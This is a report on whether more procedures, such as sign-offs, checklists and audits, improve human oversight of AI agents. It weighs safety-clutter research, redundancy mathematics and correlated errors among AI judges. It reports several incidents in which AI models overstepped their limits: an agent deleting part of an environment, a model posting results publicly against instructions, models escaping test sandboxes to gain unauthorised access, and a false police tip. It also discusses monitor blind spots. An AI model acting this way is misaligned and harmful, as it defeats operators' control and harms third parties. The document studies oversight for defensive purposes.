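# Do more procedures improve the oversight of AI systems?

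## The question and how to test it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system, judging what it does and, if necessary, correcting the system or the organisation that runs it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Santoro (2026) observes in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that when such a system causes trouble, the dominant response is to demand more documentation, more review and more "humans in the loop", meaning people who must check or approve what the system does. These additions take up overseers' time, so it matters whether they improve oversight.

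Suppose a software team's AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, changes a live system without permission. The team could require a second engineer to approve every change the agent proposes. Or it could leave the rules alone and give the agent's current reviewers its full logs and a way to directly contact the engineers who can stop or repair it. The team could do both, but reviewers have limited time, and approving changes would leave them less of it for reading logs.

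Companies have faced versions of this choice. In December 2025, a fault interrupted a cost-tracking tool that Amazon offers to its cloud customers. According to Tech Brew (2026), the Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage and blamed Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had deleted and rebuilt part of its environment. Amazon said that a person had misconfigured the access controls, and that this could have happened with any tool or none. Its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers use.

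*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added safeguards after an internal model disobeyed instructions. The model had been told to post some benchmark results only to the company's own messaging channel, but it also published them on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it. After this and similar incidents, the company paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and gave users a fuller view of its sessions. It also built an automatic monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI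 judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no counts, and the replay tested the monitor, not whether users make better decisions with a fuller view.

### Oversight, control and the other terms

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. In their example, a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, a safety officer watches for declining accuracy, and the hospital supplies records, review time and a way for front-line and senior staff to communicate. They also say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control over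 the system to act on it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which regulators often conflate. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's work to prevent failure, as a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or a programmed limit does. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance. It detects and repairs failures and gives managers reasons to prevent the next one. Near-miss reports and appeals against automated decisions both count as oversight. The distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A quality inspector at the end of a factory line can be seen as overseeing the line or as a component of a larger production system. Some oversight also happens in real time, when someone watches a system and steps in, but that person needs a control to intervene.

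For the software team, a sign-off that holds back a change is operational control that includes a human. Reading the logs to learn why the agent made the change, and then narrowing its permissions, is oversight. A team can have one without the other. A sign-off may stop a bad change, but managers may still not know how often the agent proposes one. Good logs may help them understand last night's failure without preventing another tonight. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the "sine qua non" of all oversight, and a person who approves changes without being able to spot a bad one provides only the appearance of oversight.

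A procedure is any prescribed step meant to reduce risk: a checklist, form, sign-off, review, audit or approval prompt. Administrative burden is the time, money and attention that people spend on learning procedures, following them and proving that they did. People have access to problems when they can see failures early and in detail, through data, staff, reports or inspection, and have the authority to act on them. The definition includes authority because a reviewer who sees failures but can't change anything can't correct them.

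In this report, "stable governance" means a small, settled set of rules and responsibilities that an organisation changes only on evidence. It is not an established term. An incident is evidence, so the organisation can still add a rule after a failure, but it needs some reason to think that the rule would have caught that failure or would catch the next one.

### Three positions

Defenders of procedures argue that people leave, forget and cut corners near deadlines, and that written steps keep the lessons of past failures in force even after everyone who remembers them has left. Amazon credits more than two decades of reliable operation to its Correction of Error process, in which staff review incidents together whatever the effect on customers. Amazon is praising its own method, but older industries reason the same way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety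 Case* (2026) examines a structured argument from Google's AI laboratory that a model could not scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims of its own. It objects that product tests alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, because a test is evidence about one model at one moment. Makers of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices never treat product testing as sufficient, and the review argues that AI companies should likewise provide assurance about their processes and organisation.

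However, written rules can become outdated, and an organisation with more of them has more to keep accurate. Amazon said that in one recent incident on its shopping site, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company responded by updating its guidance.

Critics reply that procedures pile up and crowd out judgement, until some become what safety researchers call safety clutter, work done in the name of safety that makes nothing safer. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) makes a strong version of this argument about AI. He distinguishes governance formalisation, meaning visible committees, policies and compliance roles, from governance control, the ability to change what an AI system does. He proposes that under growing regulatory pressure, formalisation can expand while control shrinks. He describes four mechanisms.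 First, authority fragments, as when technology, compliance, legal and data teams each own part of a lending system and nobody owns the whole. Second, symbolic bodies such as advisory committees without a veto multiply. Third, control moves to outside vendors whose models the organisation cannot inspect. Fourth, authority becomes paralysed.

Frimpong's paper is conceptual. He tests none of his propositions and calls them exploratory. The mechanisms he describes also depend on procedure to different degrees. A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor loses sight of how the model works whether or not it also sets up an ethics committee. Frimpong treats scattered authority as a loss of control, but it might still catch more errors than concentrated authority if the separate teams look for different things. Santoro's complaint is narrower and easier to accept. He argues that a reviewer at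 the end of the chain sees the effects of choices about objectives and data that others made long before. But his remedy is to add more rules earlier in the process, limiting what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone.

According to the remaining position, the main limit on oversight is whether problems reach people who can act. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The evidence was already in the test transcripts. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts,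 SecurityWeek reports, and missed a separate batch, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate the incidents. That batch contained a fourth case.

Anthropic found the fourth incident itself while preparing for METR's inspection. One case cannot show how often such preparation uncovers incidents, but it suggests that outside access can work before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic says its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, would have even more access.

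This position also holds that information alone is not enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while appearing to preserve it. Its test is whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Several of its remedies are themselves procedures, such as minimum review budgets and fixed criteria for halting a release.

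### Where procedures and access overlap

A duty to report incidents is a procedure meant solely to create access. On 9 October 2026 the Trump administration said that it now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) prompted the announcement by disclosing, among other things, that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes one such submission, a false tip about an unsolved homicide that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic told the police in the week of its October report, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

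The incidents Anthropic disclosed that day were ones it had discovered in late September, according to the White House. If the tip was among them, it went unnoticed for about ten weeks and then unreported for at most two. A duty to notify can shorten only the second delay, because a company cannot report an incident it has not found.

Some technical controls create access too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model is aggressively trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An ordinary approval prompt might stop the same action without anyone more senior learning of it.

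A reporting duty can also become mere paperwork, with organisations doing the bare minimum to satisfy the requirement and leaving the risk unchanged. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), drawing on work by Geiger and colleagues, argues that the power of documentation and audits depends on whether they get information to institutions that can use it and let outside concerns influence development. It is therefore more useful to ask who reads a form and what that person can change than whether the step is labelled "procedure" or "access".

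### Three measures

We can compare procedures as different as sign-offs, logs, statutes and checklists by whether overseers find more problems, whether their decisions improve, and how much time and attention each procedure takes. Harm avoided would be a better measure, and Gaube and colleagues choose it, but severe harms are too rare for most studies to count.

The number of problems found is the easiest of these measures to misread. If reported incidents jump after a new rule, overseers may be noticing more problems, or more may be going wrong. The count is most informative when someone knows how many problems there were to find.

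Finding a problem does not guarantee a better decision about it. The software team's second engineer might flag twice as many changes but be wrong about most of the extra ones, so that the team makes worse decisions despite finding more problems. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. The least demanding is that a human takes over when the AI system fails. The next is that the human detects the system's errors and overrides them. The most demanding is that the human judges when to rely on the system so well that the two together outperform either alone, which requires leaving the system's correct outputs in place.

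Using access takes reviewers' time, just as following procedures does. In a later and much wider search, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 years to read them, working 2,000 hours a year. Anthropic used its own models to help with the analysis, which makes such a search possible but also makes its result depend on how well those models recognise faults in models like themselves. "Full logs" may be of little use to reviewers who have no means of sorting them.

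### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how and when a step might help or harm, but not how often it does or how large the effect is. Controlled trials can measure the effect. Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without a second check and plant errors for them to find. The difference in errors found between the two groups is the effect of the check. It remains uncertain whether the planted errors resemble real ones, and whether the effect lasts after a reviewer has made a thousand approvals.

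Usage records cover that long run, showing how often people approve an AI system's actions, how fast, and how their habits change with experience. They seldom show whether an approval was right, and the company that holds the records usually decides what to publish. Surveys can reveal things that logs don't record, such as the hours staff spend on forms or the box everyone ticks without looking. But a worker who thinks a procedure is useless may be wrong, especially if it guards against something that happens once in ten years.

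Statistical studies of regulation and inspection compare many workplaces or firms over long periods and can count actual injuries and failures. They are often hard to interpret because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected sites look worse than others even when inspection works.

Investigations reconstruct a single failure in detail, including who knew what and when. Because they start from failures, they cannot show how many times the same procedure worked, and hindsight makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. They also depend on whoever writes the record. Fortune (2026) reports that before an Amazon meeting about recent outages, an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, that reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved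 AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also denies press reports that it now requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior ones. These conflicting accounts leave outsiders unsure what went wrong and which procedure, if any, Amazon adopted afterward.

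## What safety theory says about rules

Safety scientists, who study how organisations prevent accidents, have argued about written rules for decades. Most of their work concerns mines, factories, hospitals and building sites, so it applies to AI only by analogy. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed the research since 1986 and contrasted two models of workplace rules.

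In the top-down model, experts work out the one best way to do a job and managers impose it. Rules limit staff's choices, and managers treat violations as bad behaviour. In the bottom-up model, the people who do the work are the experts. Their rules are working knowledge that they keep revising, and much of their skill is in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers did not foresee.

### What each model gets right

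Top-down rules suit beginners, who lack the experience to improvise. Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, in *The fog of work*, note that they are also appropriate as "golden rules", which nobody may break because the consequences would be extreme. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, add that such rules help in emergencies, when there is little time to decide, and in joint work, where each person has to predict what the others will do. Drivers, for example, need a rule about which side of the road to use, though either side would work. In an emergency such as an AI agent deleting customer records, an engineer benefits from a fixed instruction to revoke the agent's credentials first and investigate afterwards.

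A fixed rule can also protect staff from pressure to finish. In a textbook chapter, Provan and Rae (2019) include hard boundaries and safety margins among the purposes of rules. Suppose a manager wants the software team's agent to have write access to the live database tonight because a customer is waiting. Without a rule, a junior engineer who thinks this unwise would have to win an argument with her manager. If the company already forbids such access without a tested backup, she only has to point to the rule.

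That protection weakens if managers keep both the rule and the deadline. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020) mentions a job in a shallow confined space that goes two and a half times faster without fall-arrest equipment. Managers who plan for the faster pace and then require the equipment give workers two orders they can't both obey.

The bottom-up model is better at handling exceptions. Hale, Borys and Adams warn that following a detailed rule can be dangerous in conditions it doesn't fit. Hartley and colleagues summarise the safety scientist Sidney Dekker's argument that workers face a double bind, in which they may fail to adapt a procedure when they need to, or adapt it and cause a problem. Dekker wants managers to find out why practice departs from procedure, and to help workers get better at adapting, before pressing for more compliance.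 In the 3 a.m. example, the agent might be halfway through moving records between two databases. Revoking its credentials could then leave both incomplete, and the engineer would have to know enough to notice that risk.

But unwritten practice is hard for outsiders to audit and for newcomers to learn. Hartley and colleagues studied healthcare, construction and logistics, with 30 interviews or other face-to-face sessions in each industry and 25 days of observation in each organisation. They found staff using both kinds of rule. Delivery drivers, for example, combined their formal training in lifting with experience and tips from colleagues. Adapting a rule did not necessarily make the work less safe. However, the researchers give no injury rates, so we can't tell from their study which mixture is safest.

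### How detailed a rule should be

Hale and colleagues sort rules into goals, process rules and action rules, according to how much discretion they leave. For the software team, a goal might be that the agent must never expose customer data. A process rule might require engineers to assess the risks before they grant the agent a new permission. An action rule would prescribe the behaviour itself, for example by listing the only commands the agent may run.

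An organisation that relies on action rules needs many of them, and each brings exceptions. When an accident happens even though nobody broke a rule, investigators often blame a gap in the rules, and regulators fill it with another action rule. Detailed rules also have to be updated more often to keep up with technology. For example, an AI agent's list of permitted commands becomes outdated whenever developers give the agent a new tool.

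Goals and process rules keep the rulebook short, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do in each case. Hale and colleagues say that this person needs time, motivation, competence and authority. Large firms usually have such people, while small firms tend to ask for clear and simple instructions because they can't spare staff to interpret vaguer ones. Stable governance, with its small set of settled rules, may therefore suit a large AI laboratory better than a clinic that has just bought its first diagnostic model, unless the rules are concrete.

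A small set of rules also needs someone who can remove the ones that don't work. Hale and colleagues recommend a cycle in which managers watch how staff use each rule and find out why people break it. Managers then enforce the good rules and redesign or scrap the bad ones, with help from the people who use them. When an outside regulator imposes detailed rules, the company can't scrap them. Staff may then obey the letter of a rule that makes no sense to them, while managers ask what the regulator wants instead of what would work.

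The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre where Adams worked, commissioned this analysis. Hale and colleagues admit that few studies compare good regulation with bad. They cite one study of electricity utilities, which found that flexible environmental rules helped productivity and inflexible ones hurt it, but this doesn't show how either kind of rule affected safety.

### How safety clutter builds up

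In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) says that he and his colleagues, including Drew Rae and Dekker, coined the term "safety clutter". They attribute it to duplication, generalisation and over-specification.

Duplication means doing the same thing twice. Provan describes a company that required drivers to submit a form with their route and planned breaks. The company later installed a system that tracked every vehicle around the clock, but drivers still had to fill in the form until Provan asked why and managers conceded that they probably no longer needed it. Rae, in *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the original research, reasons that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary.

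Suppose the software team's tools automatically log every change the agent makes, who approved it and which tests it passed. The risk department wants the same facts in a spreadsheet, and a customer wants them on its own form. If each copy takes ten minutes and the agent makes fifteen changes a week, an engineer spends five hours a week copying facts from the log. Giving the risk department access to the log would serve it better. Rae's reasoning applies only to true duplicates, though, so it doesn't cover a second reviewer who catches errors that the first misses.

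Generalisation means extending a step from the cases that need it to cases that don't. Provan's example is a company that requires permits for high-risk jobs, finds that they seem to work and starts requiring them for every job. Workers then complete five or ten times as many permits, become very quick at it and stop treating the dangerous jobs differently.

Requiring too many approvals can also weaken oversight. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of which delete data, and its reviewer has twenty minutes a day for approvals. If only deletions need approval, she has five minutes for each. If every action needs it, she has six seconds, and the four deletions look like the other 196 requests. Attempts to simplify procedures can also add unnecessary work. A company might replace its separate forms for chatbots, credit models and coding agents with a single form containing all their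 questions, so that the chatbot team has to answer questions about lending law.

Over-specification means prescribing a task in more detail than it needs. Provan and Rae mention a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. An AI company might require testers to enter 300 fixed questions into each new version of a customer-service model, in a set order, with a screenshot of every answer. If the new version can issue refunds and none of the questions is about refunds, the testers could spend a whole day on the list and never examine the most dangerous new ability. A rule requiring them to test every new ability before release would be shorter and would cover refunds.

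Clutter persists because adding a step is easier than removing one. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, reports that the organisations his group studied required strong evidence before removing a safety activity, but none required evidence before adding one. People can add a step after every accident, audit or safety meeting, but they have few comparable occasions to remove one. Shire and his colleagues call the result a "ratchet effect". If the software team added one five-minute step after each monthly incident and never removed any, a release would need three hours of extra steps after three years.

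Fear of blame keeps procedures accumulating. A manager who drops a form before an accident may have to explain that decision in court, while nobody has to answer for the hours spent filling it in. Hale and colleagues similarly argue that regulators are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for using excessive means against an old one.

A company can reasonably be more cautious about removing a check than about keeping one, because wrongly removing it could lead to a death, while wrongly keeping it wastes time. The people who remember why the check exists may also have left. But this doesn't justify adding steps without evidence, particularly when staff must take the time from other checks.

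Provan argues that clutter makes work less safe as well as slower. At one mine, workers had to look for hazards before each job and record them on a card. Managers told him the process was working, because people filled in the cards. He and the company checked about 8,000 cards, a month's worth, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he used it. From then on he ticked the boxes to say that everything was fine.

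Provan presents this as an example of surface compliance, in which people complete a step without the thought it was meant to prompt. The two useful cards also point to a problem with access to people who can act. The worker had reported a real hazard twice, and nobody had acted by the time he gave up. He needed a supervisor who read the cards and could order a repair, and shortening the card would not have given him one.

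*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how safety activities can also make people confident, without good reason, that something is safe. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft did this before a fatal fire in 2006. A company with 8,000 clean cards may decide that it needs fewer inspections. An AI company may likewise extend an agent's permissions because reviewers have approved its last thousand actions, even if the reviewers never looked closely at them.

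### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury itself. Writing a risk assessment for an AI agent is safety work, whereas removing the agent's permission to delete files improves the safety of its work. The assessment can lead to that change, but only if someone reads it, agrees with it, has the authority to act and does so. If each of those four conditions were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of assessments would lead to a change.

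Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also make work safer. In their 2020 talk, Rae gave three reasons why organisations do safety work: to show outsiders that they are safe, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. He said there was "very, very little specific evidence" linking safety work to the safety of work. He also said that a link certainly exists and that some safety work makes a big difference, but that it is hard to tell which work does.

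Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrative and social tasks and often couldn't state an objective for their work. Work can be useful even if the person doing it can't explain its purpose, but it is then difficult to check whether it achieves that purpose.

Regulators have a practical reason to inspect safety work instead of the work itself. Rae gives the example of a crew repairing water pipes by the roadside. Even the crew's own company has to phone the supervisor to find out where they are, and people work differently once the inspector arrives, so the inspector asks for the risk assessment instead.

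Regulators of AI agents have less excuse for looking only at risk assessments. Operators can record every action an agent takes, and an assessor with access to those records can read what the agent did without having been there. Gaps remain where the records are incomplete or too long to read, or where a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Even so, the records give AI regulators a view of the work that roadside inspectors never had.

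Dekker extends the criticism to whole industries, where he thinks safety has become bureaucratised. He argues that procedures and demands for proof of compliance have multiplied in many fields without a corresponding improvement in safety. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's article *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports a similar pattern in North American construction, where serious injuries and deaths have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. The researchers it covers consider clutter a significant reason.

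A plateau in deaths is weak evidence for this. Procedures might have prevented a rise as projects became more complicated, or the industry might have dealt with the easily preventable accidents first. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar sites that added different amounts of procedure.

### Decoupling and auditing

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a broader explanation of why organisations keep procedures that do little. They argued, as Frimpong summarises them, that organisations adopt formal structures to appear legitimate to outsiders, even when those structures have little connection with daily operations. They called this gap between structure and practice decoupling. An AI company might set up an ethics committee because investors and customers expect one, while its engineers make release decisions in meetings that no committee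 member attends.

Because of decoupling, an overseer would learn nothing about how the company releases models by reading the committee's minutes, even though the minutes would be accurate and the members might be sincere. The overseer would have to attend the engineers' meeting or compare the committee's decisions with the release records. A company whose practice differs widely from its procedures has good reason to offer the minutes instead.

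The gap between written procedure and practice can also be harmless. If engineers quietly ignore a bad procedure and do something that works instead, this decoupling protects the work, though a newcomer who follows the written procedure would be worse off.

Michael Power, who studies accounting and auditing, makes a related argument. As Frimpong describes it, audits and risk-management procedures multiply the categories in which organisations define and document risk, but don't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. The organisation starts to concentrate on what it can show to an auditor and defend afterwards. Suppose an auditor asks whether a company tested its recruitment model for bias. The company can produce a dated report to prove that it did, but it can't as easily prove that the model treats applicants fairly. If the auditor accepts the report, the company is likely to spend next year's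 budget on better reports.

This danger is greatest when auditors examine only documents. An auditor who submits invented job applications to the model and compares its decisions gets evidence that was not prepared by the company. Power's argument therefore counts more strongly against audits of paperwork than against audits in general.

### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

Frimpong's Governance Inversion Hypothesis, published in June 2026, builds on these ideas but makes a stronger claim. When structures are decoupled from practice, adding committees leaves control roughly unchanged, but under inversion it reduces control. Frimpong focuses on who has the authority to act on risks, whereas Power focuses on what an organisation knows about them.

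His four mechanisms are fragmented authority, symbolic structures, control passing to vendors, and paralysis. They might combine at a hypothetical bank whose credit model starts to reject sound applicants. The head of lending could once have switched the model off within an hour, but new regulation means she needs agreement from the compliance, legal and data teams. An ethics committee tells her it is worried but can't order anything. The bank now buys its model from a vendor with a ready-made compliance package, so only the vendor can find the fault. Each team fears liability if it acts alone, and the model keeps running while they confer.

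This is possible, but Frimpong has not tested it. He cites research he did with a co-author, which found that many AI governance roles are advisory and poorly resourced. That finding describes weak control at one moment, which is consistent with inversion, but also with ordinary decoupling and with organisations that never had much control. Inversion requires a decline in control that procedures helped to cause.

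Some of his proposed indicators would make the hypothesis too easy to confirm. He lists "excessive layers of approval" as a sign of paralysis, but they are its supposed cause, so counting them can't show whether intervention slowed down. He also predicts that organisations with many formal structures and little operational authority are more likely to experience inversion. This is nearly circular, because that combination is close to what he means by inversion.

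A better test would measure control separately from structure. Researchers could run unannounced drills at banks, asking each to suspend a faulty credit model, and record how long it took and whether the person who noticed the fault could get the model stopped. They would do this before and after a new law took effect, and at similar banks the law didn't cover. Frimpong expects the strongest effect where AI systems are complex, vendors supply them and internal authority is weak. Suppose most banks of that kind added committees and approvals because of the law, but suspended faulty models at least as fast as before, with no loss of authority or access to the vendor's system. That would refute the hypothesis, because the effect should be strongest at those banks. The same result at a single bank would not, because Frimpong doesn't claim that inversion happens everywhere.

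Comparing banks with many committees to banks with few would be less useful, because a bank may set up committees in response to losing control of its models. Committees would then look harmful even if they helped.

### Telling clutter from protection

Safety clutter has a similar problem of definition. The term means safety work that doesn't contribute to safety, so by definition removing clutter doesn't reduce safety. It is harder to show that a particular form or sign-off is clutter. Managers can look for duplication, generalisation and over-specification as signs of possible clutter, but a sign-off that applies to every case may still catch a problem in one of them.

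Provan proposes that managers ask what any safety activity contributes, how confident they are that it does so, and whether everyone affected agrees. The question about confidence is the most useful because answering it requires evidence from the activity's results, which the managers with the 8,000 cards did not have. Agreement is a poorer guide because staff may never have seen the failure that a check prevents.

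A good check can look useless when the failures it catches are rare. Suppose an approval step stops a serious fault once in every 10,000 uses on average. In a month with 8,000 uses, the chance that it stops none is (1 − 1/10,000)^8,000, or about 45%, even though the step works as intended. If each approval takes 30 seconds, staff spend about 83 hours on approvals for each serious fault stopped. That is worthwhile if the fault would have wiped a hospital's records, but not if it would have misspelt a label.

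The mine worker kept submitting cards that said all was well, even though the broken machine was a known hazard. This is better evidence against the cards than the thousands that reported no problems. Someone testing an approval step for an AI agent could create the same kind of evidence by planting a dangerous action among ordinary ones and checking whether reviewers stop it.

Provan also describes a case in which managers mistook a useful procedure for clutter. At a mine in Papua New Guinea, they wanted to drop the written risk assessment that workers completed before each job, because headquarters required it in English, which the workers didn't speak. Provan found that each supervisor filled in the cards by sitting down with ten or twelve workers, asking every one about the dangers of the job and writing down the answers. He called it the best such conversation he had seen in 20 years,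 and he credits it with the site's years without injury. One mine isn't enough evidence to show that the conversations prevented injuries, but dropping the form would have ended them too.

Shire suggests asking workers what would happen if each activity stopped. At this mine, asking that would probably have revealed the conversations. Both this question and surveys of clutter are less reliable for judging checks against rare failures.

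According to AIHS, the construction researchers define clutter as waste in the way people carry out safety activities, so one activity can be partly clutter and partly protection. Provan has seen workers fill in a week's risk cards in advance on a Sunday afternoon, and other groups use the same card for a serious discussion that changed how they did the job. If reviewers approve an AI agent's requests without checking them, the company could abolish the approval prompts, but it could also limit them to dangerous actions or give reviewers more time and the agent's full logs.

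## How much an extra check adds

Adding a second reviewer can catch some of an AI agent's dangerous actions that the first reviewer misses. How much the second reviewer helps depends largely on whether both miss the same actions. The examples in this section use illustrative numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Independent and shared misses

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the harmful changes that the software team's agent proposes, and their misses are unrelated, then both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. A third such reviewer reduces this to 0.8%. If each of n independent checks misses a share q of problems, together they miss qⁿ. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's version of this calculation, for a car with separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in a hundred, and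 three one time in a thousand.

Reviewers are rarely so independent. Both may read the same summary, written by the agent, which leaves out the table it deleted. Or both may have learned what a dangerous command looks like from the same course. Engineers speak of common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. According to Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, the tool they use most often to estimate it is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For checks, the model gives approximately:

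miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term covers problems that every check misses for the shared reason. It doesn't contain n, so adding checks never reduces it. The second term covers problems that all the checks miss separately. With q at 20% and β at 0.25, the first term is 5%, so the miss rate can't fall below 5% however many checks are added. Two checks miss 5% + (15%)², or 7.25%, and three miss about 5.3%. The second check therefore cuts the miss rate by almost 13 percentage points and the third by about two, although the third takes just as many hours.

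The case against a third check is weaker if β is small. Jones (2025) writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and Rausand reports that one industrial safety standard gives 1% to 10% for sensors. At β = 0.1, two checks miss 5.2% and three miss 2.6%, so the third still halves the misses. But these values of β are for hardware. To find shared causes, Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, staff, procedures or location. Two engineers on the same team who follow the same checklist have most of these in common.

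The model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every check at once, so it can't represent a blind spot that only two of three reviewers share.

When single failures are rare, even a modest fraction of failures with a shared cause greatly reduces the benefit of a backup. In *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*, Harden (2017) works through a NASA example in which one communication line on a spacecraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If two lines were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in a million. With common-cause rates borrowed from the nuclear industry, that chance is 1 in 14,300, and adding a third line lowers the chance of total failure only to 1 in 24,300.

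A second check is still useful. In Harden's example, the second line removes 93% of the risk. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) likewise say that adding a component generally makes the system less likely to fail, even though the failures of duplicate components are rarely independent.

### Shared errors among AI judges

Companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models. Researchers can measure how many errors these judges share, because they can give many of them the same questions and compare the answers with trusted labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Their main panel combined five small models with two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was ρ = 0.21. They then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent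 judges would carry the same amount of information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the ten judges, this gives about 3.5.

Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8%, so the second judge corrects only about 40% of the first one's errors instead of 92%.

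*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger collection of older models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they had different makers and designs. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge.

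Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels, because when a trusted label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for their ten small-model judges, the correlation barely changed. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time. The strongest models make few errors, so wrong labels could account for a larger share of them. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from noticing that an agent is about to delete a backup, so the figures for AI monitors could be higher or lower.

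### When each checker tries less hard

People may look less carefully when they know a colleague will also look, which the calculations so far have ignored. With β still at 0.25, two reviewers do worse than one reviewer who misses 20% if each of them catches less than about 59% of problems (the point where 0.25q + (0.75q)² = 0.20). If each catches only half, together they miss about 27%, and the company pays for twice the hours.

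Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that something like this happened to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently crashed because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. Norman thinks the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them, but he offers no evidence that fewer would have found it. They may all have missed it because the documents they looked at didn't show which way up the switches were.

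### What extra warnings do to a reviewer's time

An automatic rule works just as well after another is added, but a person still has to read what the rules flag. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a rule flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That makes about 209 flags a day, of which nine are for harmful actions. A reviewer who spends eight hours on them has about 2.3 minutes for each.

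After an incident, the company adds three more rules of the same quality, whose false flags all fall on different actions. The reviewer now receives about 809 flags and has about 36 seconds for each. The new rules can add at most one real flag a day, since the old rule already flagged nine of the ten harmful actions. If she used to recognise 80% of the real flags, she stopped 7.2 harmful actions on an average day. To stop as many now, she has to recognise 72% of the ten real flags, with a quarter of the time for each flag. If she can't, the company stops fewer harmful actions than it did with one rule.

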